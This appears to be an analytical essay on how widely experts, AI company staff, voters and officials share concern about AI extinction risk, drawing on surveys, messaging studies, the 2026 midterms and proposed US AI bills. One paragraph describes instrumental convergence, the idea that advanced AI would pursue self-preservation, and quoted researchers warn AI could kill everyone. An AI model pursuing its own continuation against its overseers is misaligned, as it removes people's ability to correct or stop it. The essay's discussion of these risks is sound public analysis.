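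These respondents were college graduates, not AI experts. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who thought the risk was tiny would have typed 0% or 1%, and that researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Both points are reasonable and make it unlikely that most of the researchers meant one in millions. Even so, the 5% is better evidence that researchers take the possibility seriously than of how large the risk is.

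Nonresponse is a bigger problem for the UCL survey than for the AI Impacts survey. Of those invited, 5.3% completed the UCL survey, while 14% of those AI Impacts reached got to its last question. UCL's stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started, but the team analysed responses from 4.3% of those invited. The team sent two reminders but offered no payment.

In a footnote, O'Donovan and colleagues direct readers to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which criticises their survey for having a low response rate, leaving unclear how invitees were chosen, and excluding 20% of completed responses. Their 2026 paper addresses some of these criticisms. It lists the categories of papers they searched, explains that they picked authors from these at random, and states that they kept only responses from people who had ticked a consent box. They acknowledge that respondents may be unrepresentative but don't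 compare them with people who didn't respond.

They weren't neutral either. Their paper describes AI safety as putting speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones and urges policymakers to concentrate on present harms. An open-ended question that allows only one answer suits that argument, much as a question about the probability of extinction suits AI Impacts' interests. The two teams' data conflict much less than their headlines do.

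### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025) studied the reasons for the disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) The sample was small. Only 111 of 1,090 people answered, and they were mostly academics, with some engineers and safety researchers.

In the survey, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Because these shares add up to more than 100%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can think that researchers should take a risk seriously and also that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

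Field also reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. This is one of the main reasons safety researchers give for expecting trouble. But in another of Field's results, 63% had either never heard of the idea or only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it. The 21% must therefore refer to something narrower than having heard of it. On either figure, most of these experts were unfamiliar with the idea.

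The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and Field concluded that safety advocates should start by explaining those concepts. That might help, but low concern could also be the reason for the unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample also strengthen the correlation, because they were both more worried and more familiar with the terms.

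Other surveys also find that experts are optimistic about AI but still concerned. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the 1,013 AI experts in the Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. They also discuss a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

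### Staff at AI companies

These surveys are weak evidence about the people who build the most powerful systems. In the UCL sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The best-known evidence about company staff is a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development.

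The signatures show that concern inside the industry extends well beyond a few dissidents. The employees who signed in July were probably not just repeating their employers' public position. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, the chief executives began calling for a slowdown only in September, after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned.

The number of signatures doesn't show what percentage of the workforce signed, and it isn't obvious whether to count only researchers or everyone on the payroll. The 1,100 people would be 11% of a workforce of 10,000 but about 2% of one of 50,000. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs, wanted stronger wording or never seen the letter. Signatures also don't show whether signers mainly fear extinction or mass unemployment.

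### Claims to speak for the field

Most of the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task, with 46% saying they disagreed "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". On another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58% of respondents themselves gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

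Public figures have been less careful in describing expert opinion. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article called "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", but experts were divided, and many did see a threat. In AI Impacts' first survey, from the same year, the median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, and 49% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

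Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in September 2026 that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and personally estimated the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. The "we" is also unclear, because readers could take it to mean Anthropic's safety staff, the whole company or AI experts in general. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that leading researchers had backed the statement. Their judgement as experts carries some weight, but the support of a few famous researchers can't establish what most of the field believes.

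Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, said that many people in the industry privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade", Common Dreams reported. The claim is about many people rather than most, and it may well be true. If staff also keep that fear quiet because they think few others share it, that would be pluralistic ignorance, which an anonymous survey of the companies' employees could test. But the claim goes well beyond what surveys of the wider field have found. In 2023, about one researcher in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25% or more, and that question set no deadline.

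## What goes wrong for advocates and policymakers when concern is misjudged?

Advocates who overestimate how many people share their worry may skip arguments that their listeners still need, or count on political support that never comes. Those who underestimate it may keep quiet or talk about something milder, so other worried people hear less concern than there is.

### Messages that move people who are already worried

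The case for existential risk rests on premises that people in the AI safety community rarely have to defend to each other. Most of the experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with one of these premises, instrumental convergence, so an advocate who takes it for granted could lose even a technical audience.

Advocates can misjudge which messages will work in the same way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of mortal danger moved many people in the AI safety community to act, so those people naturally expect the same warnings to move everyone else. The team tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States to find which were most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the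 most and least compelling in each set.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method can only rank messages against each other. Every choice has a winner and a loser, so one theme had to finish last even if all six would have moved people to act. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could make a big difference to its score. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one line about an AI therapist. Without that line, the theme's average was about zero, because people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. No one checked whether respondents went on to sign anything. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal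 about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Blunt warnings did better in a study of a more sympathetic audience. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential rationalist. In March 2026 Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about the book, then discussed counterarguments raised by the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had previously heard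 only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The 180 or so attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Forty of those who answered the first survey didn't answer the second, so the results may leave out people who were unimpressed. Some of those who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. There was no later survey, so it isn't clear whether the change lasted.

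The two studies are compatible. An hour of argument can persuade people who are willing to listen, even though strangers prefer a line about jobs to a one-line version of the same argument. Trippenbach and colleagues' sample is much better evidence about the general public, but they tested only slogans. The Harvard study tested a full argument and measured belief, but its audience was unusual.

The Harvard audience was also a misleading sample. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares compared this with 70% in a 2023 national poll and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. A speaker would have overestimated national support for this priority by generalizing from the audience, and underestimated it by generalizing from the university's undergraduates.

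### Poll majorities and votes

*Was this the AI election?*, an article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote in an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll that let them name any issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. An advocate who had seen Quinnipiac's 73% for concern about human survival might have wrongly told a candidate that nearly three quarters of voters were waiting for someone to act.

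After the midterms, an NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). This is far above 0.5% mostly because only the exit poll named the issue. Someone who voted mainly on the cost of living could easily have called data centers a major factor too, because many people blame them for higher electricity bills.

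Campaigns thought the subject would win votes. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding the industry to account. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) argues that this is strong evidence, because campaigns test a message before spending heavily on it. The argument has some force, but the campaigns weren't deciding independently. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its published messaging for almost half of the key battleground races.

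The most common themes in these advertisements were the cost of living and corruption. Most weren't about catastrophe, but one in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI "boosters", based on their votes and public statements. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If most House Republicans were boosters, the party's losses would have included many boosters whatever voters thought about AI.

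The ballot measures are better evidence because people voted on the issue itself. According to Gage, 40 of 41 local measures on data centers went against the industry. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. This seems right, and it means that even a political success for critics of AI wasn't a vote about extinction.

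Legislators may also misjudge voters, but election results are weak evidence of it. Newsweek gave Republicans in Congress an average score of 3.64 out of 5 for support of data centers, compared with 1.97 for Democrats. Yet in May seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their own community. Some Republicans may have thought that voters agreed with them. Others may have known that voters disagreed but expected them to vote on other issues, which the Times/Siena poll suggests was reasonable. Asking members of Congress to predict their constituents' answers to a poll question would be a more direct test.

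The AI industry's political strategists seem to have misread the mood. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that they had struggled to turn spending into victories. But by Gage's figures, their opponents outspent them. Industry-aligned groups spent $27.9 million, while AI safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million.

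### Why people might hide their fear

The opposite error, thinking that few others are worried, can sustain itself. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses a 1968 experiment to explain how. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted even when the smoke made them cough.

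Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting. Because they all do this, each student sees the others looking calm and concludes that nothing is wrong.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people to leave because it creates common knowledge: everyone knows there may be a fire, and everyone knows that the others know. People can then leave without embarrassment. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. If people stay when they see the smoke but leave when they hear the alarm, something other than doubt about the fire must have held them back.

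Yudkowsky argued that there will be no fire alarm for AGI, because the signs will always be open to dispute, even among experts. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw the first one three years later. People who wait until it is respectable to worry may therefore wait too long.

Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' survey of researchers, tentatively accepted that embarrassment suppresses caution but doubted that alarms solve the problem. Grace (2021) described a rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm was also ringing, and the person sitting with actors still didn't leave. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where customers had been especially unwilling to leave, some reportedly because they wanted to finish their meals.

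Grace thinks societies usually respond to danger without any such alarm. Evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few people speak early and accept some ridicule, which makes it easier for the next ones. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Grace and Yudkowsky both advise individuals to correct for the pull towards looking unconcerned, but they disagree about whether a group can overcome it gradually.

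Events since then fit Grace's account better, from the 2023 extinction statement to the employees' letter and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown in 2026. Yudkowsky was also right that the signs could still be disputed, and AI development has continued.

The public may not be in the position of the students in the smoke, since people in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll slightly overestimated each other's alarm. Grace also noted that Latané and Darley favoured a different explanation, in which people who see others relaxed don't interpret the smoke as dangerous. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people are hiding their fear, an anonymous poll can reveal it. If other people's calm has stopped them from becoming afraid, a poll will find little fear, and only visible concern from others would change their minds.

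### Courage and the fate of SB 1047

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that many advocates, especially those who work in policy, wrongly expect officials to find the risk of extinction absurd, so they talk about something that sounds more respectable. He adds that when they do mention extinction, they seem ashamed of it, which leads their listeners to take the risk less seriously.

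Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where the other guests were encouraged to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were "much bigger than that". The official feared that AI would improve itself into a superintelligence and wipe everyone out, starting in perhaps three years.

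The other evidence comes from requests for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Of the people they had a slight personal connection to, almost all responded well and most gave a solid endorsement.

Soares acknowledges that selection shaped this evidence. Famous people who received unsolicited emails mostly didn't reply. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, although some of the officials praised the book privately. Soares couldn't recall any failures among the people reached through slight connections, but admitted there were probably a few, since the table meant to track every attempt had become chaotic.

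This is decent evidence that some prominent people are more receptive than timid advocates assume, but poor evidence of how many are. The mildest favourable reaction was only that the issue was important and people should discuss it, which falls well short of agreeing with the book's title. The officials who gave only private praise may have been hiding a real fear because they thought voters or colleagues would mock it, or they may just have been polite to an author.

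Soares and a friend also disagreed about what went wrong with SB 1047, a California bill that Soares summarises as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for enforceable rules. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft the bill, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law.

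Soares concluded that the bill was too modest for politicians to understand its purpose. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares saw these as objections to regulating an ordinary industry. A bill calling for annual reports can't have sounded like a response to a threat to everyone's life, and Soares thinks the mismatch made people suspicious.

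Soares admits that he and the friend both found support for what they already believed, so the bill's fate couldn't settle the argument. Cruz and Vance are also odd examples to cite, because neither had a vote on a California bill. A bolder bill would have given its opponents more to attack, though it might also have started a more useful debate. Later, the friend said the endorsements coming in were "slightly breaking" their picture of what was politically acceptable, but added that bluntness working in 2025 didn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

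Some of this advice risks the first error. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers don't. That is a good answer to anyone who calls the worry a fringe view, but a well-informed sceptic could reply that more than half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' main question in 2023 put the risk below 10%. Advocates can state their own view plainly without claiming that the whole field shares it.

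### Whether persuaded outsiders would help

Knowing how many people are worried about AI doesn't tell us whether their involvement would make it safer. Rationalists argued in 2022 about whether it would. Some thought most people could understand the simple basic case for concern, which is that it seems unsafe to build something far smarter than us. They also thought the community was too quick to discount outsiders' judgement and ability to act.

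Others accepted that the basic case was simple but doubted that people persuaded by it would do anything useful. They argued that there are many more ways to make the situation worse than better, and that people grasp how powerful AI could become more easily than how dangerous it could be. They cited OpenAI, whose founders had at first hoped to give everyone access to AGI, and AI researchers who reported a substantial chance of extinction but kept building AI. The doubters conceded that rationalists and effective altruists had made big mistakes too, which weakens the case for leaving the problem to them.

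*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that allow a partial test. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

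The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require companies to limit how fast their systems' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. By December 2026, members of Congress were drafting law about self-improving AI, the danger that the official at Soares's dinner raised and the other guests had avoided.

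This is some evidence that outsiders can understand the stranger parts of the problem, but it doesn't yet show that they will solve it. None of the bills has passed, the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Hashim expected a strong bill to pass early in 2027, partly because the Democrats' large majorities would reduce the need to compromise. But Irwin, Hashim and Ford warned in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that many different types of Democrat had won, with little consensus among them.

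The bills also bear on a strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommended a year earlier, which was to mobilise people around everyday harms and then steer that pressure towards testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. In 2026 voters angry about costs and data centers elected a new Congress, and bills with such measures were under consideration a month later. That fits the prediction, but in the meantime the industry had itself warned about catastrophe and AI had become much more capable. Either could have prompted the bills without the campaign.

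Trippenbach and colleagues also warned that such campaigns might produce only shallow fixes. The local votes on data centers wouldn't require anyone to test a model, but they could affect how fast AI develops. After the election, Hashim reported, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data center capacity.
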